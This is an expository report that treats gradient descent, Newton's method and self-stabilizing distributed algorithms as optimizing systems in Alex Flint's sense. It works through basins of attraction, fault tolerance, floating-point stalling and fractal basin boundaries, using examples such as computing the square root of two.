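# Self-stabilizing algorithms and iterative numerical methods as optimizing systems

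## What an optimizing system is

An iterative numerical method computes an answer by repeatedly improving an estimate until further steps barely change it. A self-stabilizing algorithm is a set of rules for a network of machines that guarantees the network will return to correct operation from any state. The two come from different areas of computing. Within limits, though, both will still reach a correct result if someone overwrites their working data in the middle of a run, which most programs will not.

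In the 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of states from any of a larger set of starting states, and that continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. The definition is meant to capture what a program that finds the minimum of a function has in common with a team of people building a house. A ball in a valley is a simple example, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone knocks it sideways.

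People who work on AI risk care how optimization is defined because many of their arguments depend on what powerful systems would optimize for. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page by researchers in agent foundations (roughly, the theory of what agents are), reports that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people mostly feel they know optimization when they see it. Under an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, optimization has taken place when part of the world ends up in a condition that ranks high in some agent's preferences and would hardly ever arise by chance. Flint's definition doesn't require an agent with preferences, so it puts balls and trees in the same broad class as robots. *Defining optimization* similarly counts even very simple systems of this kind as optimizers, though not very interesting ones.

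### States, basins and targets

A state, which Flint calls a configuration, assigns a value to everything in the system that can vary. The state space is the set of all states. The target set contains the states the system tends toward, and the basin of attraction contains all the states from which the system, left alone, reaches or approaches the target set. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems (anything whose state changes over time according to a rule) call the target set an attractor, and Flint acknowledges that the idea is very close to theirs.

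A simple example is a program that stores one number and repeatedly halves it. The state is the number, the target set contains only 0, and the basin is the whole number line. Zero is also a fixed point, meaning a state that the update rule maps to itself. Starting from 8, the program goes through 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on. In exact arithmetic it never reaches 0, so the basin has to include states from which the system only approaches the target.

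The target set must be smaller than the basin, or the definition would let in far too much. Daniel Filan had raised the awkward case of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle and so holds the molecules to a small portion of the places they could be. Flint rules it out on the ground that the basin and the target set are the same here, namely the states with the water inside. A molecule that somebody moves outside has no tendency to go back. (How much smaller the target set must be, and who gets to choose the state space, are disputed matters.)

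One can prove that a system fits this picture by proving two properties, closure and convergence. Suppose *f* is the update rule, so that a system in state *x* moves next to *f*(*x*). Closure means that *f*(*x*) is in the target set whenever *x* is, so a system inside the set stays there when no fault occurs. Convergence means that for every *x* in the basin, the sequence *x*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*f*(*x*)), … enters the target set or comes arbitrarily close to it. The hour hand of a clock reaches twelve from every starting position and then moves on, so it satisfies convergence but not closure.

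The terms "closure" and "convergence" come from the theory of fault tolerance. Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and convergence*, used them to define what it means for a system to tolerate a class of faults. They applied closure to a larger set containing the legal states, which the system must not leave while faults continue. Arora and Kulkarni (1998), in *Detectors and Correctors*, call any set of states closed if a program never leaves it by its own steps. This report uses closure in that sense and applies it to the target set.

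Perturbations can be transient faults or persistent noise. A transient fault corrupts the state and then stops, leaving the system's rules unchanged. *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025) gives memory corruption, lost messages and reboots as examples. Persistent noise introduces errors at every step. Tixeuil (2009), in *Self-stabilizing Algorithms*, similarly distinguishes transient faults, which stop at some point in the run, from intermittent faults, which can occur at any time.

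### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness, one of Flint's three measures for comparing optimizing systems, depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo without losing its tendency, and how large each disturbance can be. The ball in the valley tolerates changes to its position and velocity, but it stops rolling if it is turned into a cube. Adding a robot that moves the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust to some disturbances but vulnerable to new ones. The system can then overcome a barrier across the slope, which gravity alone could not, but a single flipped bit in the robot's memory may be enough to make it fail.

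The working post *Draft: The optimization toolbox* expresses doubt that any single intuitive measure could capture this and suggests a procedure instead. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The procedure starts with a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps emitting small moving patterns called gliders. It flips one cell, runs the grid for 1,000 generations, counts the gliders, and then repeats the test for each remaining cell. The post does not run the calculation but predicts a sharp split, with most flips either harmless or ruinous.

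Duality is the extent to which one can separate the engine, which does the optimizing, from the object, which the engine optimizes. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the engine and the vase is the object. In the halving program, the code is the engine and the stored number is the object. A tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk, but it has no clean separation of this kind because no part of it does the growing while another part undergoes it. Flint observes that highly dualistic systems may withstand damage to the object but be brittle when the engine is damaged.

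Retargetability is how easily a small change can give the system a different target set while keeping it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot move the vase to a different spot. Someone would have to reshape the valley to make the ball settle elsewhere, or edit the genes in all the tree's cells to change the shape of its leaves. The halving program is easy to retarget because adding 1 after each halving makes it converge to 2 instead of 0.

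*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a post that builds on Flint's essay, formally defines two of the measures. A pattern is robust for a target within a range of surroundings if it reaches the target from every one of them. It is retargetable for a list of targets if, for each target, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that target within the same range of surroundings. The post leaves open how to measure "small". It also suggests that the two qualities may conflict. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer is retargetable because changing its input changes its output, but for the same reason any disturbance that reaches the input sends it to the wrong target.

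### Is the perturbation clause redundant?

Flint's definition has a clause about starting states and another about perturbations. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review of *The ground of optimization* that the second clause is redundant. Kosoy wrote that the tendency must continue as long as a perturbation does not push the system out of the basin.

Suppose the next state depends only on the present one, through the rule *f*, and a fault replaces the current state *x* with another state *y* in the basin. The system then passes through *f*(*y*), *f*(*f*(*y*)) and so on, just as it would have if it had started at *y*. Since the system converges from every state in the basin, it still heads for the target set. If there are several faults, the same reasoning applies to the state left by the last one. For example, if the halving program has reached ⅛ and someone changes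 the value to 1,000, the next value is 500, because the program keeps no record of its earlier values.

Computer scientists had been reasoning this way for decades. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) says, almost in Kosoy's terms, that one can regard the state after the last fault as a new initial state. Dijkstra introduced self-stabilization in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974). His definition requires the system to reach a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it began in, and does not mention perturbations. A legitimate state is one from which a distributed system behaves as specified, so the legitimate states are the target set. The basin is then the entire state space, and no corruption of the state can take the system out of it.

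Kosoy's objection seems right, but robustness is still a meaningful idea if we treat it as a question about the size and shape of the basin. Most basins have an edge, and one still has to find out which faults push the system over it. Checking faults one at a time can mislead. Suppose the rim of the valley is three metres from the bottom and each knock moves the ball two metres outward. One knock leaves the ball inside the valley, but two in quick succession push it over the rim.

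Arora and Kulkarni handle this with what they call a fault-span, a set of states that contains the program's correct states. Neither the program's steps nor the faults can take the system outside it. If the whole fault-span lies inside the basin, the system recovers once the faults end, no matter how they were bunched. No such set exists inside the valley for the ball and its two-metre knocks, because each knock can begin where the previous one left off.

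### What the argument assumes

The condition that the next state depends only on the present one is easy to violate by accident. For example, a program might move its number toward 0 by at most 1 in the first step, at most ½ in the second, at most ¼ in the third, and so on. If the number starts at 1, it reaches 0 in one step. But if a fault resets it to 1 after ten steps, the remaining steps add up to less than 1/500, so it stays near 1. Kosoy's argument still holds if the state includes the step counter, because the fault then pushes the pair (number, counter) out of the basin. Anyone who looked only at the number would misjudge the basin, because whether the program gets from 1 to 0 also depends on the counter.

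The argument also needs the perturbations to stop, because it starts from the state after the last one. If an outside disturbance adds 1 after every halving, the toy program settles at 2 instead of 0 from every start. Arora and Kulkarni allow only finitely many faults in a run. They say that it is in general impossible to guarantee progress if faults occur forever, but that a long enough period without faults is sufficient. Where a system can make progress despite endless faults, they suggest treating the faults as actions of the program. The toy program's rule would then be "halve, then add 1", and its target would be 2.

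Tolerance of continuing errors must therefore be proved separately. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (Dolev, Hendin and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for a network of machines that must repeatedly agree on a value. The protocol recovers from any starting state and then keeps working while new corruptions arrive, as long as they hit fewer than about a sixth of the machines in any round and fewer than about a third of the machines are malicious.

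Next, the faults must alter only the state, not the rules. If a fault changes "halve" to "double", every number except 0 diverges, and the old basin no longer shows which states converge. Papers on self-stabilization usually state this condition explicitly. *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (2026) specifies that the algorithm's code must be protected from transient faults, for instance by being stored in more resilient memory. Flint instead insists on describing the whole physical computer, including the program. A damaged program is then just another state, and Kosoy's argument holds without the extra condition, but the basin shrinks to the states in which a working computer is running the right code.

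Finally, nothing outside the system may choose its next step. Suppose the toy program stores two numbers, and a scheduler (Dijkstra called it a "daemon") decides at each step which one to halve. If the scheduler always picks the first number, the second never changes. The current state no longer determines what comes next, so which states belong to the basin depends on what the scheduler is allowed to do. Dijkstra required convergence whatever the scheduler chooses. *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* (2026) defines an algorithm as self-stabilizing *under* a given scheduler. If the basin contains only states from which every permitted sequence of choices leads to the target, a perturbed state is again as good as a fresh start, provided the remaining choices would also have been permitted from a fresh start.

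### Why computations make good tests

We can often list the states of a computation and prove that it converges from every state in the basin, because the variables, their possible values and the update rule are all known. Nobody can do the same for a building site, where a proof would have to show that the builders will replace a wall that went missing overnight. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* uses Life for much the same reason, because its rule is deterministic and simple enough for explicit definitions. Life also has no built-in boundary between agent and environment that might settle the question of duality in advance.

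The time a computation takes to recover can also be measured. For self-stabilizing algorithms, the usual measure is the stabilization time, which *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) describes as the time from the last fault until the system is back in a valid configuration for good. Numerical analysts similarly count iterations. Tixeuil remarks that self-stabilization has more in common with mathematical convergence to a fixed point than with the usual engineering approach of keeping spare copies and taking a majority vote. Flint opens with a numerical example, a few lines of code that compute the square root of two.

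## Computing the square root of two

Flint's program finds √2 by minimizing (*x*² − 2)², which is 0 when *x*² equals 2 and positive everywhere else. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an estimate a short way downhill. The slope of (*x*² − 2)² at *x* is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). On each pass, the program multiplies this slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the estimate. The estimate starts at 1, and the program stops once the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero.

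*The ground of optimization* makes two strong claims about the program. The first is that the program will still converge to √2 if someone overwrites the estimate at any point in the run, and the essay counts every number the computer can represent as a starting configuration. The second is that, given time to converge fully, the program will output exactly the same bits as it would have without the interference. Neither claim is quite true of this program, but a much older method of computing square roots comes close to satisfying both.

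### Which overwritten estimates recover

One pass of the loop replaces *x* with

*x* − 0.001 · 4*x*(*x*² − 2) = *x*(1.008 − 0.004*x*²).

Each pass multiplies the estimate by the factor in brackets. The factor is slightly above 1 when *x* is between 0 and √2, so the estimate grows, and below 1 when *x* is above √2, so the estimate shrinks. At √2 the factor is exactly 1, so √2 is a fixed point. So is −√2, because the factor depends only on *x*². Zero is also a fixed point, since 0 times anything is 0.

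The table gives the result of overwriting the estimate with six different values.

| New estimate | What the program does next |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stops at once, with 0 as its answer |
| −1 | Converges to −√2 |
| 10 | Moves to 6.08, then 5.23, and converges to √2 |
| 16 | Moves to −0.256 and converges to −√2 |
| 22 | Moves to −20.4, then 13.5, and converges to √2 |
| 23 | Moves to −25.5, then 40.5, then −225, and soon crashes |

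Zero fails because the halting test only checks whether the slope is close to zero, which is also true at the local maximum between the two minima. Any estimate within about 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ of zero also passes the test, because the slope there is roughly −8*x*. Without the test, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would grow by 0.8% per iteration and eventually reach √2.

The jump from 16 to −0.256 is an overshoot. When *x*² exceeds 252, at *x* ≈ 15.87, the factor becomes negative and the estimate changes sign. When *x*² exceeds 502, at *x* ≈ 22.4, the factor is below −1, so each update increases the estimate's magnitude and flips its sign. Starting from 23, the estimate exceeds 10⁹⁴ in magnitude after seven updates, and Python then raises an overflow error when computing (*x*² − 2)².

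Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, derived these edges for the same update, in units that put the two minima at 1 and −1. He also proved that with a step size this small, the quantity being minimized falls on every pass from any starting point inside the outer edge. For example, an estimate that starts at 22 crosses zero twice before settling, but (*x*² − 2)² still falls on every pass.

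Hofmann points out that the sign of the estimate doesn't determine which root it reaches. Positive estimates below 15.87 lead to √2, those from 15.87 to about 21.0 lead to −√2, and those from 21.0 to about 22.1 lead to √2 again. The bands keep alternating up to the edge at 22.4, and each is roughly a fifth as wide as the one before. An estimate exactly on the border between two bands lands on 0 after one or more passes and stays there.

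Only a small part of Flint's stated basin is left. Computers usually store numbers like these in a 64-bit floating-point format, which keeps about 16 significant digits and a separate exponent, so it has as many numbers between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias* (Xia, Massei and colleagues, 2022) gives the format's range as roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10³⁰⁸, which is more than 2,000 doublings. The estimates that reach either root run from about 10⁻⁹ to 22.4 in size, or about 34 doublings. They make up around 1.7% of the format's finite numbers, and by symmetry only half of them lead to √2.

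If a fault replaced all 64 bits at random, the program would recover the right answer less than 1% of the time. About half the possible values are so large that it would diverge, and nearly all the rest are so close to zero that it would stop immediately. Random replacement is a harsh test, since a person with a debugger would probably type in something like 3 or 10, and the claim is right for modest positive numbers. The essay says that every basin has a finite extent, and in its first example the edge is much closer than "any number whatsoever" suggests.

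### Speed and step size

The program converges slowly near √2. If the estimate is off by a small error *e*, the slope is about 16*e*, so one pass removes 0.016*e*, or 1.6% of the error. Each further correct decimal digit takes about 143 passes. A run from 1 needs roughly 1,290 passes before it halts, and overwriting the estimate with 10 adds about that many again. The large error adds few passes because the program removes most of it in the first few and uses the rest to refine the last digits.

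A larger step would speed this up but shrink the basin. In Hofmann's analysis, a step of 0.0625 raises the share of a small error removed in each pass from 1.6% to about 100%, leaving an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. It also moves the basin's outer edge in from 22.4 to √10, or about 3.16. The program would find √2 from 1 in a few passes but would diverge after a jump to 4.

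Above a step of 0.125, the program no longer converges to √2. At 0.14, almost every estimate inside the outer edge ends up alternating between two values, either about 1.125 and 1.588 or their negatives. The program still fits Flint's definition, with those four values as the target set, but it no longer computes a square root.

In *From Stability to Chaos*, Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) found a cubic update of this kind in a family of regression problems and divided its behavior into five phases. As the step size grows, training goes from steady improvement to temporary rises in the error, then to repeating cycles, chaos and divergence. Problems with more variables can also have much more complicated basins. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) shows that for matrix factorization (writing a matrix as a product of others), the set of starting points that converge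 has a fractal boundary when the step is large. Near such a boundary, it is practically impossible to predict whether a small disturbance will prevent convergence.

### Are the answers identical?

The program as written stops when the slope falls below 10⁻⁸, which happens when the error is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. An undisturbed run from 1 approaches √2 from below and stops at about 1.41421356175. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10, the program approaches √2 from above and stops at about 1.41421356299. More than five million floating-point numbers lie between those two answers. Even runs that approach from the same side usually give slightly different answers, because each stops at the first estimate that passes the test.

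Flint allows the program time to converge fully, so it is fairer to remove the halting test and let the loop run. Rounding then stops the estimate before it fully converges. Between 1 and 2, neighboring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2⁻⁵² apart, or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If an update is less than half that gap, the computer rounds the new estimate back to the old one. The update is 0.016 times the error, so it has no effect once the error is below 0.5/0.016, or about 31 gaps.

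This leaves about 31 numbers on each side of √2 where the program can get stuck. The total, after accounting for the rounding in each operation, is 63. A run that approaches √2 (1.414213562373095 to 15 decimal places) from below stops at the lowest of these numbers, 1.414213562373088, and one that approaches from above stops at the highest, 1.414213562373102. If a fault puts the estimate somewhere inside this band, the program leaves it there.

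The two runs produce outputs that are identical to the last bit only when both make their final approach to the square root of two from the same side. Overwriting the estimate with 0.3 does not change the final answer, but overwriting it with 10 does.

Xia and colleagues analyzed this kind of stalling in general. In one example, they minimized (*x* − 1024)² with an 8-bit format, and gradient descent was stuck at the wrong number from the eighth step on, even though the format can represent 1024 exactly. One remedy they study is stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close each neighboring number is, so small updates sometimes take effect. This would keep Flint's program from getting stuck, but the claim about identical bits would still be false, because the estimate would keep moving between the numbers next to √2.

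### Newton's method

The older method replaces *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*:

*x* ← (*x* + 2/*x*)/2.

If *x* is too large then 2/*x* is too small, so their average should be closer to √2 than the worse of the two. Johnson (2015), in *Square Roots via Newton's Method*, traces the rule back to the Babylonians, around 1000 BCE or earlier. Today it is usually presented as a case of Newton's method, which solves an equation *f*(*x*) = 0 by following tangent lines. (For most other equations the basins are far less tidy.)

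Here *f*(*x*) = *x*² − 2, and the curve has slope 2*x* at *x*. The tangent line at the current estimate starts at height *x*² − 2 and reaches zero after moving left by (*x*² − 2)/(2*x*). The next estimate is therefore

*x* − (*x*² − 2)/(2*x*) = (*x* + 2/*x*)/2.

Starting from 1, the method gives 1.5, 1.41667, 1.4142157 and 1.41421356237469, and the fifth step is correct to 24 digits. If someone changes the estimate to 100, the next estimates are 50.01, 25.02, 12.55, 6.36, 3.34, 1.97, 1.49, 1.4162 and 1.414215. The tenth step after the change is correct to 12 digits and the eleventh to more than 16. The first several steps roughly halve the estimate, and after that it converges very quickly.

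A change of variable explains both stages. Let

*u* = (*x* − √2)/(*x* + √2).

Write *x*′ for the next estimate. Putting the terms over a common denominator gives *x*′ − √2 = (*x* − √2)²/(2*x*) and *x*′ + √2 = (*x* + √2)²/(2*x*). Dividing one by the other cancels the 2*x*, so the next value of *u* is exactly *u*². After *n* steps, *u* has become its starting value raised to the power 2ⁿ. *Newton's Method as a Formal Recurrence* uses the same substitution to obtain an explicit formula for the *n*th estimate. For √2 it is

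*x*ₙ = √2 · (1 + *u*₀^(2ⁿ))/(1 − *u*₀^(2ⁿ)),

where *u*₀ is the starting value of *u*.

Repeated squaring sends *u* to 0 if its size is below 1, and *u* = 0 means *x* = √2. The size of *u* is the distance from *x* to √2 divided by the distance from *x* to −√2, so it is below 1 exactly when *x* is closer to √2, which means *x* > 0. The basin of √2 is therefore all the positive numbers, and every negative estimate leads to −√2. At *x* = 0 the method divides by zero and Python raises an error. This is arguably better than what happens in Flint's program, which stops normally and leaves 0 as its answer.

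Ernst Schröder reached this result in 1870 by a laborious calculation for the equation with roots 1 and −1, as Gutierrez and Galilea Martín (2020) describe in *A characterization of the dynamics of Schröder's method for polynomials*. A few years later, Arthur Cayley used the substitution above to give a short proof for any quadratic with two distinct roots. Both allowed complex numbers, where the basins are the half-planes on either side of the line midway between the roots.

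### How quickly Newton's method recovers

The method also converges quickly because each step squares *u*. When *u* is small, the relative error of the estimate is about 2*u*. If *u* is 10⁻³, its next values are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step, which is called quadratic convergence. Johnson derives this directly from the error, showing that a small relative error δ becomes about δ²/2 after one step. Gradient descent with Flint's step size converges linearly, removing a fixed proportion of the error at each step.

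The number of steps needed to bring the relative error down to ε is about

log₂( ln(2/ε) / ln(1/|*u*₀|) ),

rounded up. For 16 digits this gives 5 steps from 1, 11 from 100 and 24 from a million. For large estimates, doubling the size of the jump costs one extra step. A very small estimate is no worse than a very large one, because *x* and 2/*x* have the same average and so lead to the same next estimate. A jump to 0.02 costs exactly as much as a jump to 100.

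In 64-bit arithmetic, the only positive numbers that fail are those below about 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, for which 2/*x* is too large to represent. The estimate then becomes infinity and stays there. A fault that replaced all 64 bits at random would therefore leave the estimate in the basin of √2 nearly half the time, compared with less than 1% for Flint's program. Most of the remaining faults would produce negative numbers, which lead to −√2.

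Flint's claim about identical bits also holds for Newton's method. Tracing the rounding near √2 shows that every positive estimate, apart from those tiny ones, ends at the same 64-bit number, roughly 1.41421356237309492. A run started at 1 and a run disturbed to 100 will agree to the last bit if both continue until the estimate stops changing. The closest 64-bit number to √2 is the next one up, but rounding the average pushes the method down from it.

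The halting test can also make runs end at different numbers. In *Square roots*, Downey gives a loop that stops when the new estimate equals the old one, but warns that testing floating-point numbers for exact equality is dangerous. He says it is safer to stop when the change falls below a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁷. With that rule, the run from 1 stops at 1.41421356237469, and the run that jumped to 100 stops at 1.41421356237384. Both are accurate enough for nearly any purpose.

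### Choosing the target set

Whether a program has recovered depends on its target set, which the update rule does not specify. If the target set is {√2}, a jump to −1 takes either program out of its basin. If it is {√2, −√2}, both programs recover from the same jump. The basin of Newton's method then contains every real number except 0, and the basin of gradient descent contains every number between −22.4 and 22.4 except 0 and the isolated points from which it reaches 0. Either root may do for someone who only needs a number whose square is 2, but −√2 cannot be the length of a square's diagonal.

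A single-point target has another problem in floating-point arithmetic. No floating-point number equals √2, so Flint allows the closest representable number instead. If the target is exactly that number, none of the ordinary runs discussed here reaches it. Newton's method settles one gap away. Gradient descent gets stuck 31 gaps away without its halting test and stops nearly three million gaps away with it. Gradient descent could reach the target only through an exceptionally lucky starting value or fault.

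A more sensible target is a small interval around √2, such as all numbers within 10⁻⁹ of it. Flint's program satisfies closure for this interval because each pass shrinks the error without overshooting, and rounding is far too small to push the estimate out. The program also enters the interval after finitely many passes from anywhere in its basin for √2, whereas in exact arithmetic it would normally only approach √2 itself. However, the interval contains about nine million floating-point numbers, so reaching it does not guarantee that two runs will produce the same bits.

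*C-language floating-point proofs layered with VST and Flocq* (Appel and Bertot, 2020) gives a computer-checked proof of such a result for a short C program that uses Newton's method in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. For an input of 2, the gap between neighboring numbers near the answer is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The proof shows that whenever the estimate is more than 16 gaps above √2, the next one is smaller, even after rounding. Once the estimate is within 16 gaps on either side, all later estimates are within 3 gaps.

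They prove that the loop ends by observing that it continues only while the estimate is falling, and that the estimate can take only finitely many floating-point values. The estimate is a variant function, computer scientists' term for a quantity that falls with every step outside the target set and cannot fall forever.

The theorem covers only undisturbed runs, and the loop's stopping condition can make a disturbed run return a wrong answer. The program starts at or above the square root, so in a normal run the estimate falls until it is very close to the answer. But if the input is 2 and someone overwrites the estimate with 0.5 just before a pass, the next estimate is (0.5 + 4)/2 = 2.25. This is larger than 0.5, so the loop ends and the program returns 2.25. A few more Newton updates would have brought the estimate close to the square root again. A safer test would check whether *x*² is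 close to 2, because that depends only on the current estimate.

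## Newton's method on general equations

Newton's method applies to any equation *f*(*z*) = 0 for which one can compute the slope *f*′(*z*). It repeats the update

*z* ← *z* − *f*(*z*)/*f*′(*z*).

For *z*² − 2 = 0, Newton's method reaches the nearer root from every starting estimate except 0, but few other equations behave so predictably. Even for cubic equations, a tiny change in the starting estimate can change which root the method reaches, and some estimates never lead to a root.

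Polynomials such as *z*³ − 2*z* + 2 show both problems clearly. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power, and a polynomial of degree *d* has *d* roots, counting repeated and complex roots. A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1, and corresponds to the point (*a*, *b*) in a plane, so a basin is a region of that plane.

### How close is close enough

Close to a root, Newton's method usually converges quickly and with certainty. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, gives a short proof under two conditions. The slope must not change too abruptly, meaning its values at any two points differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. It must also stay away from zero, meaning 1/|*f*′(*z*)| never exceeds some number β.

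Let *e* be the distance from the current estimate to the root. Newton's method replaces the curve with its tangent, and under the first condition the tangent differs from the curve by at most *Le*²/2 at the root. Dividing by the slope converts this error in height into an error in *z*, so the next estimate is at most (*L*β/2)*e*² from the root. If *e* is below 2/(*L*β), the new error is smaller than *e*, and the errors then shrink quadratically.

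No polynomial of degree two or more meets the second condition everywhere, because its slope is zero somewhere in the plane. The proof still works if both conditions hold in a disk around the root with radius at most 2/(*L*β). For the root 1 of *z*³ − 1, substituting *L* and β shows that an error *e* becomes at most *e*²(1 + *e*)/(1 − *e*)², which is less than *e* whenever *e* is below 1/3. The method therefore still converges to this root after a fault that leaves the estimate within 1/3 of it.

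When the conditions fail at the root itself, Newton's method may still converge, or it may diverge. The slope of *z*² is zero at its root, and the update is *z* ← *z*/2. This is the halving program from the start of this report, and it converges linearly. Gonzalez gives the cube root function as a worse case. Its slope is infinite at 0, the update is *x* ← −2*x*, and the method diverges from every start except the root.

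### Three basins with one boundary

The polynomial *z*³ − 1 has three roots, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1: the number 1 and the pair −0.5 ± 0.866*i*. Newton's update for it is

*z* ← (2*z*³ + 1)/(3*z*²).

When *z* is close to 0, the next estimate is approximately 1/(3*z*²), which is very large, and its direction from 0 depends on the direction of *z*. An estimate that starts at 0.001 jumps to about 333,333. One that starts at 0.0005 − 0.00087*i* jumps about as far, but toward the root −0.5 + 0.866*i*, and one that starts at 0.0005 + 0.00087*i* jumps toward the remaining root. Far from the roots, each update brings the estimate about a third of the way back to 0 and hardly changes its direction. After about thirty updates, the three runs reach three different roots, although they started within 0.002 of one another.

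The same thing happens near many other points. Newton's method takes three points, one of them about −0.794, to 0 in one step, so a small distorted copy of the pattern around 0 surrounds each of them. Nine more points lead to those three in the same way, and so on without end. The result is a fractal boundary, which has fine detail at every scale. All three basins share this boundary, which is called the Wada property, so every disk around a boundary point, however small, contains starting points that lead to each root.

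Wagemakers, Srivastava and Sanjuán (2026) measured this boundary in *Basin Adjacency Graphs*. They chose random pairs of starting points a distance ε apart, with ε ranging from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.01, to estimate how often a displacement of that size changes the root. The proportion of pairs that led to different roots fell roughly as ε^0.571. If the boundary were smooth, the exponent would be 1, and making the displacement ten times smaller would make such pairs ten times rarer. Here the displacement has to be about 56 times smaller for the same reduction.

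The exponent also gives the dimension of the boundary, 2 − 0.571 = 1.429, which lies between the dimension of a smooth curve (1) and that of a filled region (2). A separate method, which counts the connected patches in a square grid of starting points colored by the root each one reaches, gave nearly the same figure. The count grew as the 1.424th power of the number of points along a side, so doubling the resolution produced about 2.7 times as many patches.

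As with √2 and −√2, how much this matters depends on the target set. If the target set contains all three roots, it matters very little, because the boundary has zero area and every starting point off it leads to a root. But if only the root 1 is in the target set, even a tiny fault near the boundary can make the program converge to the wrong root.

### A cycle that is not a root

Newton's method can fail to reach any root of *f*(*z*) = *z*³ − 2*z* + 2. The slope is *f*′(*z*) = 3*z*² − 2. At 0, *f* is 2 and the slope is −2, so the next estimate is 0 − 2/(−2) = 1. At 1, both *f* and the slope are 1, so the next estimate is 1 − 1/1 = 0. The method then alternates between 0 and 1 forever and never reaches the only real root, which is about −1.769.

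The cycle also attracts nearby estimates. An estimate ε close to 0 moves to about 1 + 1.5ε², and an estimate 1 + δ close to 1 moves to about 6δ. Two updates therefore turn ε into roughly 9ε², which is much smaller than ε when ε is small. For example, starting at 0.1 gives 1.0142, 0.0797, 1.0091, 0.0522, 1.0040 and 0.0233. On the real line, every starting point between about −0.12 and 0.13 converges to the cycle.

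Suppose a run has nearly reached −1.769 when a fault overwrites the estimate with 0.1. The run will never converge to the root. It still satisfies Flint's definition of an optimizing system, but with {0, 1} as the target set, and it returns to that set quickly after any further small disturbance. This robustness is undesirable because it keeps the program away from the answer.

*The Weierstrass Root Finder Is Not Generally Convergent* (Reinke, Schleicher and Stoll, 2020) explains that an attracting cycle of Newton's method persists when the polynomial's coefficients change slightly, so whole regions of polynomials have one. A polynomial of degree *d* can have up to *d* − 2 such cycles, and each can have any length from 2 upward.

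The limit of *d* − 2 comes from counting the critical points of the update rule, where its slope is zero. A polynomial with *d* distinct roots gives 2*d* − 2 critical points. Every root attracts at least one, which leaves at most *d* − 2, and every attracting cycle must attract one of those. For a cubic, the only one left is the average of the three roots, so if Newton's method reaches a root when started there, no attracting cycle exists. For *z*³ − 2*z* + 2, the average is 0, which is on the cycle.

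### Starting points that find every root

Choosing suitable starting points can avoid these difficulties. In *How to Find All Roots of Complex Polynomials by Newton's Method*, Hubbard, Schleicher and Sutherland constructed a list of at most 1.11 *d* log² *d* starting points for polynomials of degree *d*, where the logarithm is natural. For every such polynomial whose roots all lie within distance 1 of 0, Newton's method converges to each root from at least one point on the list. Any polynomial can be rescaled to meet this condition. For degree 100, the list has at most about 2,350 points. If all the roots are real, 1.3*d* points are enough.

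Their proof uses the method's simple behavior far from the roots. There, the *d* roots look like a single root repeated *d* times, and each update multiplies the estimate by roughly (*d* − 1)/*d*. Each root also has an immediate basin, the connected part of its basin that contains the root. This region can be tangled near the roots, but it always extends to infinity through at least one channel. Hubbard and colleagues proved that every root has a channel of at least a certain width. Therefore, if enough points are evenly spaced on a few circles enclosing all the roots, each root has at least one of these points in one of its channels.

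*Newton's Method in Practice* (Schleicher and Stoll, 2015) also gives a test for when a program has found a root, based on the length *s* of the latest step. The ratio *f*′(*z*)/*f*(*z*) has absolute value 1/*s* and equals the sum of 1/(*z* − α) over all the roots α. If the nearest root is at distance *c* from *z*, each of the *d* terms is at most 1/*c* in absolute value, so 1/*s* is at most *d*/*c*. Therefore *c* ≤ *ds*, and some root lies within *ds* of *z*. If *d* estimates have disks of this radius that do not overlap, each disk contains exactly one root and the search is complete.

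The test depends only on the current estimate and the step computed from it. An earlier fault therefore cannot make the program accept a bad value, whereas it could in the C program that halted when its estimate stopped decreasing. A run that alternates between 0 and 1 takes steps of length 1 and never passes the test, so it wastes time but doesn't return a wrong answer.

Schleicher and Stoll tried Newton's method on four polynomials of degree 1,048,576 and found every root. They placed the starting points on a single circle, where 2.5*d*^(3/2) points, or 2,560 per root, are proven to be enough. Four per root were enough for three of the polynomials. For the fourth, which was built with random coefficients, four per root missed 2,126 roots, but eight per root found them all. For one polynomial, 430 of the roughly 4.2 million starting points converged to attracting cycles instead of roots,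 while none did for the other three. Other starting points found the roots that those 430 might have reached.

Most of the work in these computations went into moving estimates from the starting circle to the region of the roots. A run typically needs a number of updates proportional to *d* just to get there, so *d* separate runs need on the order of *d*² updates. *On the Efficient Global Dynamics of Newton's Method for Complex Polynomials* (2011) shows that the method comes close to this minimum when started from such a circle.

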